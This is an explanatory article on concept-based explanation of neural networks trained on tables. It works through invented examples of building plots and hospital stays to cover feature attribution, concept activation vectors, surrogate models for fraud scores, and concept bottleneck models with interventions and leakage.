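# Concept-based explanation of neural networks trained on tabular data

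## Neural networks on tables and the idea of explaining them by concepts

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a named feature of the case, either a number or a category. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that every feature in such data, such as a patient's age, is meaningful by itself, unlike a single pixel of a photograph. The columns have no natural order, so swapping two of them does not change what the data means.

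A neural network trained on a table predicts one column, the label, from the others. It does this through many steps of arithmetic, which may compute a quantity that a person would recognise, such as the ratio of debt to income. Concept-based explanation tries to find and state that quantity. A concept here is a quantity or property, computed from several columns or from a condition on them, that a person can name or write down.

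An invented register of building plots will serve as the example.

| Plot | Width (tens of metres) | Depth (tens of metres) | Soil | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | clay | no |
| B | 1 | 4 | sand | no |
| C | 2 | 4 | sand | yes |
| D | 4 | 2 | clay | yes |

Suppose the authority's only rule was that a plot needs more than 600 square metres, which is 6 in the units of the table. Plots A and C have the same width but different outcomes, and B and C have the same depth but different outcomes. Width and depth matter only through their product, the area, and soil does not matter.

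### From a row to a prediction

A feedforward network passes the row through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes one layer as

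a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

where a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ holds the numbers from the layer before, W the weights, b the biases and σ the activation function. The row itself is a⁽⁰⁾, with a category such as soil recoded as zeros and ones. Training starts from arbitrary weights and biases and changes them in small steps so that the predictions come closer to the known labels.

The activation function has to be nonlinear, because otherwise any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and no weighted sum of width and depth equals their product. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and ELU, which maps them to values that level off smoothly towards −1. Practical networks rarely use squaring, but it is more convenient for a network small enough to work by hand. In this example, one hidden neuron computes (w + d)² from width w and depth d, and the other computes (w −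 d)². The output neuron takes a quarter of the first, subtracts a quarter of the second, and subtracts 6. For plot C, the hidden neurons give 36 and 4, so the output is 9 − 1 − 6 = 2. For plot B, they give 25 and 9, so the output is −2. Because (w + d)² − (w − d)² = 4wd, the output is always wd − 6, the area minus the threshold.

Each of these neurons assigns one number to every possible row x, so each is a function f(x), however much arithmetic lies between the row and the neuron. Wetzel's networks have two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, but one can still ask which function a given neuron computes without following the individual weights.

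### The latent model and its gradient

A network that sorts rows into two classes usually ends with a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1 that can be treated as a probability. Plot C's output of 2 becomes 0.88, and plot B's −2 becomes 0.12. The network without the sigmoid is the latent model, here f = wd − 6. The sigmoid always increases, so f ranks the plots in the same order as the full network F. F equals 0.5 where f equals zero.

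The reason for removing it is the gradient, the list of a function's partial derivatives with respect to its inputs. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one column changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For f = wd − 6, the derivative with respect to width is d and with respect to depth is w, so the gradient at plot C is (4, 2). A deep plot gains more area than a shallow one from the same extra width.

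The sigmoid multiplies both derivatives by F(1 − F). At plot C this factor is about 0.105, so the gradient becomes (0.42, 0.21), which is still usable. For a plot measuring 5 by 8, f = 34 and the factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so rounding error can swamp the gradient. Wetzel points out that the sigmoid is almost flat wherever the network's output is close to 0 or 1, which suppresses the information a gradient would carry.

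### Which columns mattered, and what the network made of them

Most methods for explaining a prediction are feature attributions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the user's question as which features mattered and by how much. The answer is a vector with one number per column, which divides the credit for a single prediction among the inputs.

One simple version multiplies the size of each derivative by the size of the feature, as *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) describes for clinical tables. For plot C, width scores 4 × 2 = 8 and depth scores 2 × 4 = 8. The two scores tie on every plot because both equal the area. Soil gets no score because a category can't change by small amounts, so it has no derivative.

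Shapley values, a method from game theory, do no better here. The calculation reveals the columns one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each column changes the expected output when it is revealed. If the output is the product of two independent columns that each average zero, revealing the first leaves the expected output at zero. The column revealed second therefore gets credit for the whole product, and averaging over both orders gives each column half. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that any number of such columns receive equal shares, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

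Equal shares can also hide which columns interact. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent columns averaging zero, at the row (1, 1, 1). Every column scores 1, as it would for the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Yet in the first function, a small change to x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of the same change to x₁.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) partly remedies this problem with attribution by extending Shapley values to pairs of columns, separating the joint effect of two columns from the effect of each. In the case of the zero-average product, all the credit then moves to the pair, which establishes that the two columns act together. But a single number for a single row is compatible with a product, a ratio or many other functions, and someone still has to work out which.

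An explanation by concepts describes the function the network computes, which is to multiply width by depth and compare the result with 6. A reader can predict from this description, but not from the scores of 8 and 8, that doubling a plot's width and halving its depth won't change the network's output.

The explanation also has to be true of the network, which can't be established from the table alone. In the register above, width plus depth comes to 4, 5, 6 and 6, so the rule "width plus depth exceeds 5.5" fits the four permit decisions as well as area does. A network trained on these rows could have learned either rule. The width-plus-depth rule would grant a permit to a strip 10 metres wide and 55 metres deep, which should not get one because its area is only 550 square metres.

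Wetzel set up a case of this kind with four columns. In one class both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were above 1, and in the other both were below 1, so either product was enough to tell the classes apart. A formula fitted directly to the labels used only x₁x₂. It described the data well but not the trained network, whose latent output closely followed x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and correlated only weakly with either product.

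### Kinds of interpretation

Some explanations are built into the model's design, and others are produced by a separate procedure after training. Rudin and colleagues argue strongly for built-in explanations where decisions are serious, because a later explanation may describe something other than the model. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. By their account, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS, found that race was important in it, and wrongly concluded that race was important in the same way in COMPAS itself.

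A method can be partly readable by design and partly explained afterwards. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) presents a network for tabular data whose prediction is a weighted sum of learned features, only some of which are active for any one row. The sum is readable by design, but the short rules that give the features a meaning come from a separate program run afterwards, which does not find a rule for every feature.

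Wetzel also distinguishes local interpretations, which concern one row (why did plot C get its permit?), from global ones, which concern what the network computes in general. XNNTAB allows both, since its weights are the same for all rows while the active features vary from row to row. How easily a person can take in an explanation depends on the table. Explaining one decision means reading about 3 active features on average for a table of spam emails, and about 115 for a table of forest cover.

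Checking for a suspected concept is also different from discovering an unknown one. To check whether a neuron represents area, one can compute the area of each plot and see whether the neuron's output follows it. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) offers a tool for similar checks, which measures how strongly and how selectively neurons respond to given concepts. Such checks can only confirm concepts on the list they are given. If the list contains perimeter but not area, a neuron that follows area may well match perimeter, because plots with larger areas tend to have larger perimeters. Discovery needs no list, but Wetzel considers it very hard in general. A table with 30 columns has 435 pairs of columns, and each pair can be combined as a product, a ratio or a difference.

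A network's mechanism is distinct from its function. The hand-made network's function is to compare area with a threshold, which it does by squaring a sum, squaring a difference and subtracting. Neither hidden neuron computes the area, which first appears at the output, and a network wired differently could perform the same function. Wetzel's own method aims to identify the function and ignores the mechanism.

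### When a network is worth explaining

This effort makes sense only if there is a reason to use a network on a table. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues saw little reason to, because most algorithms performed about equally well on tables and it was often difficult even to beat logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. The other standard choice was gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.

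That judgement is now dated. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tables, found that networks performed similarly to or better than boosted trees. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's October 2026 standings, in which the best ordinary network, RealMLP, has a rating of 1,476, against 1,411 for LightGBM and 1,400 for CatBoost, two widely used versions of boosted trees. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, and a 65-point lead means winning about six comparisons in ten. But these scores are for tuned models combined into ensembles. On a separate set of 98 classification tables, RealMLP falls behind CatBoost when both run with default settings.

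Linear models trail by much more on those 98 tables, where tuned RealMLP would be expected to beat a tuned linear model on about four in five. But the average is a poor guide to any single table. In Elhadri and colleagues' tests on forest cover, with 581,012 rows, a plain network scored 0.87 and logistic regression 0.48 on a measure where 1 is perfect. On a table of 1,000 credit applicants, logistic regression came out slightly ahead, 0.70 to 0.69, and it has no hidden concepts to look for. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared default models on 1,815 tables in *OmniTabBench* and found that networks tended to win on tables with more rows and a larger share of categorical columns, while trees did better where the columns had skewed distributions.

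A newer kind of network, pretrained on large numbers of mostly synthetic tables, leads the current rankings. TabPFN is the best-known example. Such a network takes as input both the labelled rows of a new table and the row to be predicted, so its neurons are functions of a single row only when the labelled rows are held constant. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, shows that tuned ordinary networks, which are trained on one table at a time, still outperformed the company's new model on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and on tables where the test rows come from a later period or from groups, such as hospitals, that were absent from training.

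## What counts as a concept in a table

A person can define a visual concept by showing examples of it, without specifying which arrangements of pixels count. To test whether a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, defined "striped" with a set of striped pictures.

In the register of building plots, a large plot is a row of numbers like any other, and someone collecting examples of large plots has to multiply width by depth first. Table columns also already have names, so it is less obvious what a concept adds. "Age under 25" might count as a concept, or just as a column with a cut-off.

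Concepts can be easier to label in tables than in images. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) note in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that human-defined concepts generally require extra data in which someone has marked the concept, particularly when the inputs are pixels. In a table, the rows that meet a condition such as "age under 25" can be found from the age column, so no one has to mark them by hand.

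### Four definitions of one concept

Researchers have defined concepts in tables in at least four ways. The network from the register outputs width times depth minus 6 and illustrates how these definitions differ.

| Definition | Area in the register | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A true-or-false condition on columns | "Width × depth is above 6", true for C and D | How far above 6 a plot lies |
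| A group of columns with a learned score | Width and depth, with one number per plot | How the score combines the two columns |
| A rule for the rows that activate a feature | "Both sides at least 20 m, and one at least 40 m" | Whether the rule holds for other plots |
| A formula, up to a relabelling of its values | w·d, or equally (w·d)² | The scale on which the network stores area |

A true-or-false condition is the easiest to check, and it is enough for some concepts. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) gives the example of a "luxury property", which has an area of at least 250 square metres, is no more than 2 kilometres from the centre and was built in 2020 or later. If the concept is area itself, a condition records only whether the area reaches a cut-off. Plots of 20 by 40 metres and 50 by 80 metres both count as true, although the network's outputs for them are 2 and 34.

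The tabular network TabCBM defines a concept as a group of columns with a learned score. This definition preserves such differences, but someone still has to work out whether the score multiplies width and depth or adds them.

The rule in the table above, like those that Elhadri and colleagues attach to the features of XNNTAB, combines cut-offs on single columns. It fits all four plots but excludes a 30 by 30 metre plot, whose area is 900 square metres. Cut-offs on width and depth mark out rectangles, but the plots of exactly 600 square metres lie along a curve, so a short rule can only approximate the concept.

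A formula can match the curve exactly, but it can still be relabelled, because a neuron that outputs the square of the area ranks the plots of land in the same order as one that outputs the area.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues designed a well-developed test for the true-or-false condition, originally for images. It tests for the concept in the activations of a whole layer, not in a single neuron. Let f_l(x) be the list of activations that layer l produces from row x, and let h_k be the rest of the network's computation, which turns this list into the output for class k, before any sigmoid.

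1. Run rows that meet the condition and rows that don't through the network, and record f_l(x) for each.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. It compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so its boundary is flat.
3. Take the vector v of length one that stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards the rows that meet the condition. This is the concept activation vector.
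4. For each row of class k, compute how fast the output changes as the activations move along v.

The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(f_l(x) + εv) − h_k(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f_l(x)) · v.

If S(x) is positive, a small push towards the concept raises the output for the class.

In the hand-made network for the plots, the activations of the two hidden neurons, (w + d)² and (w − d)², are (16, 0) for plot A, (25, 9) for B, and (36, 4) for both C and D. The area is above 6 exactly when the first activation exceeds the second by more than 24. The vector at right angles to this boundary is (0.71, −0.71). For every plot, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is the output neuron's weights, (0.25, −0.25). The sensitivity is therefore 0.25 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.71, or about 0.35.

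The condition "soil is sand" fails at step 2. It holds for plot C but not for plot D, and the two plots have identical activations, so no classifier can separate them.

However, four rows are too few to determine the vector. A classifier that checks only whether the first number exceeds 30 also separates C and D from A and B. Its vector is (1, 0) and its sensitivity is 0.25. Its boundary corresponds to a width plus depth of about 5.5, which is the alternative rule that fitted the same four permit decisions.

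Kim and colleagues score a concept's effect on a whole class as the share of the class's rows for which S is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept almost always favours the class, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. Even a meaningless set of examples yields a vector, so they retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random comparison examples. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5.

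### Conditions on columns in TabNet

Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, extended the method to tables by writing each concept as a true-or-false condition on columns. Their score is the average of S over the rows of a class, so it keeps the size of the effect as well as its sign. They applied it to TabNet, a network that processes a row in several decision steps and selects which columns to use at each step.

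Their first table was synthetic, with 1 million training rows and 100,000 test rows. The label was 1 if the product X₁X₂ was negative and 0 if it was positive. Neither column predicts the label alone, and the other columns are irrelevant. Pendyala and Choi tested six conditions:

- X₁ and X₂ have opposite signs, as two conditions, one for each order. Both imply label 1.
- X₁ and X₂ have the same sign, as two conditions, both positive or both negative. Both imply label 0.
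- X₅ is positive, and X₁₀ is negative. Neither has any bearing on the label.

For class 1, the opposite-sign conditions had positive scores and the same-sign conditions had negative ones. For class 0 the signs were reversed. The linear classifiers for X₅ and X₁₀ did no better than guessing, and the significance test removed both.

This is a mild test because each of the four relevant conditions fixes the label completely, so any accurate network should give the right sign. The conditions also already combine X₁ and X₂ in the way that determines the label. If the list had contained only "X₁ is positive" and "X₂ is positive", the sensitivities would have tended to cancel, because raising X₁ favours class 0 when X₂ is positive and class 1 when X₂ is negative. A user could then have concluded that neither column mattered.

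The second table was Adult, a standard set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The five conditions were being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and having a doctorate. In the training data, the share of people earning less than $50,000 falls in that order. The scores followed the same order when the example rows came from the training or test data.

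Pendyala and Choi also tried to generate example rows by drawing each column independently and uniformly from its range. This failed on the Adult dataset, where the accuracy of the linear classifiers varied widely at every decision step. Real columns depend on one another, and independent draws produce combinations such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The network was not trained on such rows, so its activations on them are a poor guide to how it represents real people. Examples of "under 25" need to follow the distribution of real rows with an age under 25, including the other characteristics that tend to go with youth.

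CTGAN, a generative model for tables, supplied such rows by learning the joint distribution of the columns and sampling from it. Pendyala and Choi describe training one CTGAN on the rows that meet a condition and another on the rest, or, more simply, training one on the whole table and sorting its output by the condition. With CTGAN's rows, the scores again followed the order in the training data. To check their diagnosis, they returned to the synthetic table, whose columns are independent, and found that uniform draws gave almost the same results as the original rows.

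The matching order on Adult is weaker evidence than it looks, because counting the low earners in each group would give the same order without examining the network. Pendyala and Choi ran a more informative experiment in which the network itself varied. They trained several TabNets on altered versions of Adult, so that the gap between women and men in predicted high incomes differed from one network to the next. As that gap shrank, the difference between the scores for "female" and "male" shrank towards zero. The score therefore reflects something about the trained model, at least for a concept that is itself one of the columns.

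### How much the score depends on the sample

The result also depends on which rows serve as examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied this in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, using Adult, again with "female" and "male", as well as images and text. They compared the rows that meet a condition with N rows drawn at random, varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each size. The variance of the vector fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, but in most settings the variance of Kim and colleagues' score stayed about the same.

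This score counts signs, so a row whose sensitivity is close to zero flips between counting fully toward the concept and not counting at all, however precise the estimate of the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into many runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue against splitting the examples. They replace each vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. Under a Gaussian model, they derive a value of α for which the score from one vector trained on all the examples has the same mean as the averaged score and no larger variance. Pendyala and Choi's average of S also has no jump at zero, but a few rows with steep gradients can dominate it.

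### Directions for concepts the network does not use

A stable score can still be misleading. In the register of four plots, the classifier could not detect soil from the activations. Suppose that in a longer register, most plots on sand were large and most plots on clay were small. The hidden neurons would still receive no input from soil, but a classifier could predict soil from area. Its vector would point roughly in the direction of area, and "soil is sand" would get a positive score, even though changing a plot's soil never changes the output.

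In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this error with synthetic images. They trained a network to detect striped triangles on data in which only triangles were red. The concept "red" then received a high score, as did "striped" and "triangle". Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, so it probably did not rely on red. In another test, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although classifiers could detect it in both.

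They recommend computing vectors for several layers and checking how similar the vectors for related concepts are. In the hand-made network, the vectors for area and for width plus depth have a cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same direction, so a score for one partly measures the other. The same problem arises in the Adult dataset, where the column for family relationship includes the values "husband" and "wife", so a vector for "female" almost inevitably reflects marriage as well.

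Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that a concept's vector can depend strongly on the often arbitrary choice of examples without the concept. For "under 25", the comparison group could be everyone aged 25 or over, or a random sample of all ages.

Two studies of TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, show that reading a quantity from a network's activations can be very different from controlling it. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave the model tables in which the label was a·b + c. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations trained to predict a quantity, recovered the product a·b well from the middle layers. More complex probes did no better, which suggests that these layers represent the product in a simple linear form. But when they probed for the coefficients of linear functions using activations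 pooled from separately fitted tables, the probes failed because each fit encoded the coefficients differently.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), the experimenters tried to shift the output of a later version of the model. They computed a direction that distinguishes tables with a multiplicative relationship from tables with an additive one and added it to the activations, but this did not work. They explain that TabPFN works out the relationship afresh from the labelled rows each time, so no stable direction transfers from one table to another. The experiment concerned the type of relationship, not the value of a·b, so it does not show whether TabPFN uses the product that Gupta and colleagues found. A successful probe does not show this either.

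### Concepts the user has to supply

Concept activation vectors, like any check against a list, can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. Using a large existing vocabulary can lessen this problem. For emergency-department records, Knauer and colleagues used several hundred diagnosis codes as concepts, from broad groups such as circulatory diseases to single conditions. They compared every code with every neuron in TabPFN's 24 layers of 192 neurons. For each pair, they measured the strength of the association and the share of the neuron's total association that belonged to that code. They then shuffled the rows to see which values could arise by chance.

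Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly associated with a specific code on both measures. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), an earlier study of the same kind of data, also found that most neurons matched no particular diagnosis, with exceptions such as a neuron that may encode signs of injury from transport accidents. TabPFN may still have medical concepts, but spread them over many neurons or use combinations of columns that have no diagnosis code.

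### Explaining any model through a surrogate

Concept activation vectors require hidden layers and gradients, which boosted trees lack. They also describe a class of rows, whereas a fraud analyst has to decide about one transaction. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) addresses both limits by training a surrogate network to imitate the original model's scores using named concepts. The surrogate needs only the original model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any type of model.

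The surrogate has two parts. A concept model takes the row x and estimates a probability pᵢ that each concept i is present. A distillation model takes the same row and assigns each concept a weight αᵢ. The imitated score is the sum of αᵢpᵢ over all concepts. Training minimises

λ · (error in imitating the score) + (1 − λ) · (error in predicting the concepts),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The analyst gets a list of the concepts present and the contribution of each to the score.

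Bento and colleagues tested the design on about 5.5 million transactions from an online retailer, 2% of which were fraudulent. Fraud analysts labeled 2,643 transactions for six concepts, including "suspicious email" and "good customer history". Random forests trained on most of these transactions then produced approximate concept labels for the 460,000 uncertain transactions used to train the surrogate. The final test of the concepts used 506 transactions that the analysts had labeled.

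The results below report fidelity and concept AUC. Fidelity is 100% minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the original's. Concept AUC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a transaction with a given concept above one without it, averaged over the six concepts. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | Fidelity to LightGBM | Concept AUC | Fidelity to a neural network | Concept AUC |
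|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| Concept model first, then weights | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |
| Together, but imitation errors do not alter the concept model | 87.20% | 76.28% | 95.26% | 77.58% |
| Separate models, one for each task | 93.31% | 78.12% | 98.44% | 78.12% |

Training both parts together improves imitation but can distort the concepts. An adjustment that brings the score closer to the original may make the estimate for "suspicious email" less accurate. The alternatives in the middle rows are meant to prevent this. The loss was modest here, at most 1.7 percentage points of concept AUC.

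The fidelity figures are harder to interpret. A fidelity of 91.43% means that the surrogate's score is off by 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but even a constant guess would have high fidelity if the original scores lie close together. A more serious problem is that the weights come from the full row, so information outside the six concepts can still affect the score through them.

The weights are also never negative and always add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the concept probabilities. "Good customer history" was about twice as common among legitimate transactions as among fraudulent ones, yet its contribution to the fraud score can't be negative. The surrogate can reach a low fraud score only by shifting weight to concepts with low probabilities. The contributions therefore show an analyst how the surrogate computed its score, but LightGBM may have computed a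 similar score differently.

Building the concepts into the model would remove the gap between explanation and model. Bento and colleagues also tried this, but the resulting network was less accurate. With the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate transactions, it caught 60.59% of the fraud, compared with 65.55% for the ordinary network and 68.31% for LightGBM.

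## Layers forced to carry named concepts

In the surrogate that Bento and colleagues built for fraud analysts, information outside the named concepts could still affect the score through the weights. A concept bottleneck model prevents this because one of its layers has exactly one neuron for each named concept, and the later layers receive only the values of those neurons. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form. Versions from 2009 recognised faces and animals, but networks that go directly from the input to the label became more popular.

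The network computes f(g(x)), where the encoder g turns a row x into concept scores and the head f turns those scores into a prediction of the label.

### Training on a small medical table

In the invented table below, a doctor has marked two concepts for each patient, and the label is the number of days the patient spent in hospital. Urea is in millimoles per litre, creatinine in micromoles per litre and white cells in billions per litre.

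| Patient | Urea | Creatinine | Temperature (°C) | White cells | Dehydrated | Infected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 80 | 36.8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 80 | 38.9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 160 | 39.1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 75 | 36.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dehydration tends to raise urea more than creatinine, so a high urea-to-creatinine ratio is one sign of it. With both measured in the same units, the ratio is 150 in patient 1. It is only 75 in patient 3, close to the 67 in the healthy patient 4, but the doctor saw other signs of dehydration in patient 3 at the bedside.

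Joint training adjusts the encoder and the head together to minimise

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ],

where i runs over the rows and j over the concepts. L_Y is the error in the label, L_C is the error in a concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Suppose that partway through training the encoder gives patient 3 a dehydration score of 0.2 and an infection score of 0.9, and the head computes 1 + 2 × dehydration + 3 × infection. The predicted stay is 4.1 days instead of 6. With squared errors, the label contributes 1.9² = 3.61 to the loss and the concepts contribute λ(0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.65λ.

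Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two alternatives:

- In sequential training, the encoder first learns the concepts alone. The head then learns to predict the label from the encoder's scores.
- In independent training, the head learns from the doctor's marks, and receives the encoder's scores only once the finished model is in use.

A sequentially trained head can adapt to the encoder's mistakes, for example by giving less weight to an unreliable dehydration score. Only joint training also lets errors in predicting the label change the encoder, with the same risk of distorting the concepts as in Bento and colleagues' surrogate.

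The balance depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. No single value suits every table, partly because the two errors have different units. Measuring the stay in hours instead of days multiplies the squared label error by 576, so the same λ gives the concept error far less relative weight. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for grading knee X-rays and λ = 0.01 for recognising birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a critique that reused both values, states that its results depend heavily on this choice.

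### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The knee task used 36,369 X-rays labelled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The root mean square error in the predicted grade was 0.418 for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model did as well as the ordinary network with all of it. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of them, the joint model 19.9%, and the sequential and independent models about 24%.

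These inputs are images, but Koh and colleagues also analysed a linear case that applies directly to tables. They assumed d normally distributed columns, k concepts that are weighted sums of the columns plus noise, and a label that is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. They then compared an independent bottleneck with a single regression from the columns to the label. The excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. As the number of rows grows, they found that

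(excess error of the bottleneck) / (excess error of the single regression) ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 30 columns, three concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.18, so the bottleneck removes at least 82% of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to 0.55.

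The benefit comes from the assumption that the label depends on the columns only through the concepts. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call this the Markov assumption in their survey *What's in the Bottle?* and write it as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the concepts are known, the rest of the row adds no information about the label. A table that includes age will often violate this assumption, because an older patient may stay longer than a younger one with the same two conditions. The model then either loses the information about age or passes it through a neuron named for a different concept.

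### Correcting a concept by hand

The doctor can see that patient 3's dehydration score of 0.2 is wrong and replace it with 1. The head then computes 1 + 2 + 2.7 = 5.7 days, much closer to the true 6. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction an intervention. It needs no retraining, and it helps most where an expert can judge the concept more easily than the label.

They simulated interventions on the knee X-rays by replacing predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but it did best with all ten concepts corrected because its head had been trained on true concept values.

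Accurate predictions do not guarantee that corrections will work. A joint model for the knee task was trained with too little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), and replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Replacing the nonlinear head with a linear one also made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

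For tables, the value of a correction depends on where the concept comes from. If the concept is a fixed formula of the columns, such as body mass index, one can calculate it exactly and add it as a column, leaving an expert nothing to correct. Koh and colleagues compare this hand-built approach, called feature engineering, with their own, which learns to predict the concept from the inputs. Learning makes sense for a concept like dehydration, which takes judgement to label. For patient 3, the correction also gave the model bedside information that the four columns lacked.

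An intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show what would happen if the patient changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate even if treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

Corrections are also harder to make when the head receives unsquashed scores (logits), which have no natural value for "yes". Koh and colleagues set the neuron to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". In the bird task, they also tried squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 before the head. Corrections then worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

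Correcting many concepts one by one takes time. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents a bottleneck model in which correcting one concept also updates related ones. The encoder predicts a normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean for each concept and a covariance matrix. Suppose patient 3's logits for dehydration and infection have means of −1.4 and 2.2, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. If the doctor's "yes" raises the dehydration logit by 4.3, the expected infection logit rises by half as much, and its score goes from 0.90 to about 0.99. The method made interventions more effective on synthetic tables and on photographs. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) extends this to already trained bottleneck models by training only the part that predicts the covariances.

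This shortcut relies on correlations in the training data. If dehydration and infection usually occur together there, correcting one will push the other in the wrong direction for a patient who has only one of them.

### When a score carries a second variable

Leakage occurs when a concept neuron carries information beyond its named concept and later layers use that information. In a second invented hospital, patients stay one day, plus five days if they are dehydrated and three if they are over 75. Dehydration is the model's only concept, and the four kinds of patient below are equally common.

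| Dehydrated | Over 75 | True stay | Concept score | Prediction (10 × score) | Prediction with the score set to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| yes | no | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

Every dehydrated patient scores above 0.5 and every other patient scores below it, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. The predicted lengths of stay are also perfect, but only because the score encodes age as well as dehydration. A doctor would think a score of 0.9 meant more confidence in dehydration than 0.6, when the difference is entirely due to age.

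An intervention that replaces each score with the concept's true value raises the average squared error from 0 to 8.5. A model using dehydration alone would predict 2.5 days for patients without it and 7.5 for patients with it, for an average squared error of 2.25. The leaky model is therefore more accurate than this model before the intervention but much less accurate after it. The same thing may have happened to Koh and colleagues' knee model with λ = 0.01.

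Increasing λ gives only limited protection against leakage. The scores in the table have an average squared concept error of 0.085, so the leaky model has a lower joint training loss than the one that doesn't leak unless λ exceeds about 26. A more flexible head could distinguish the four kinds of patient using scores of 0, 0.01, 0.99 and 1. The concept error would then be 0.00005, and λ would have to exceed 45,000.

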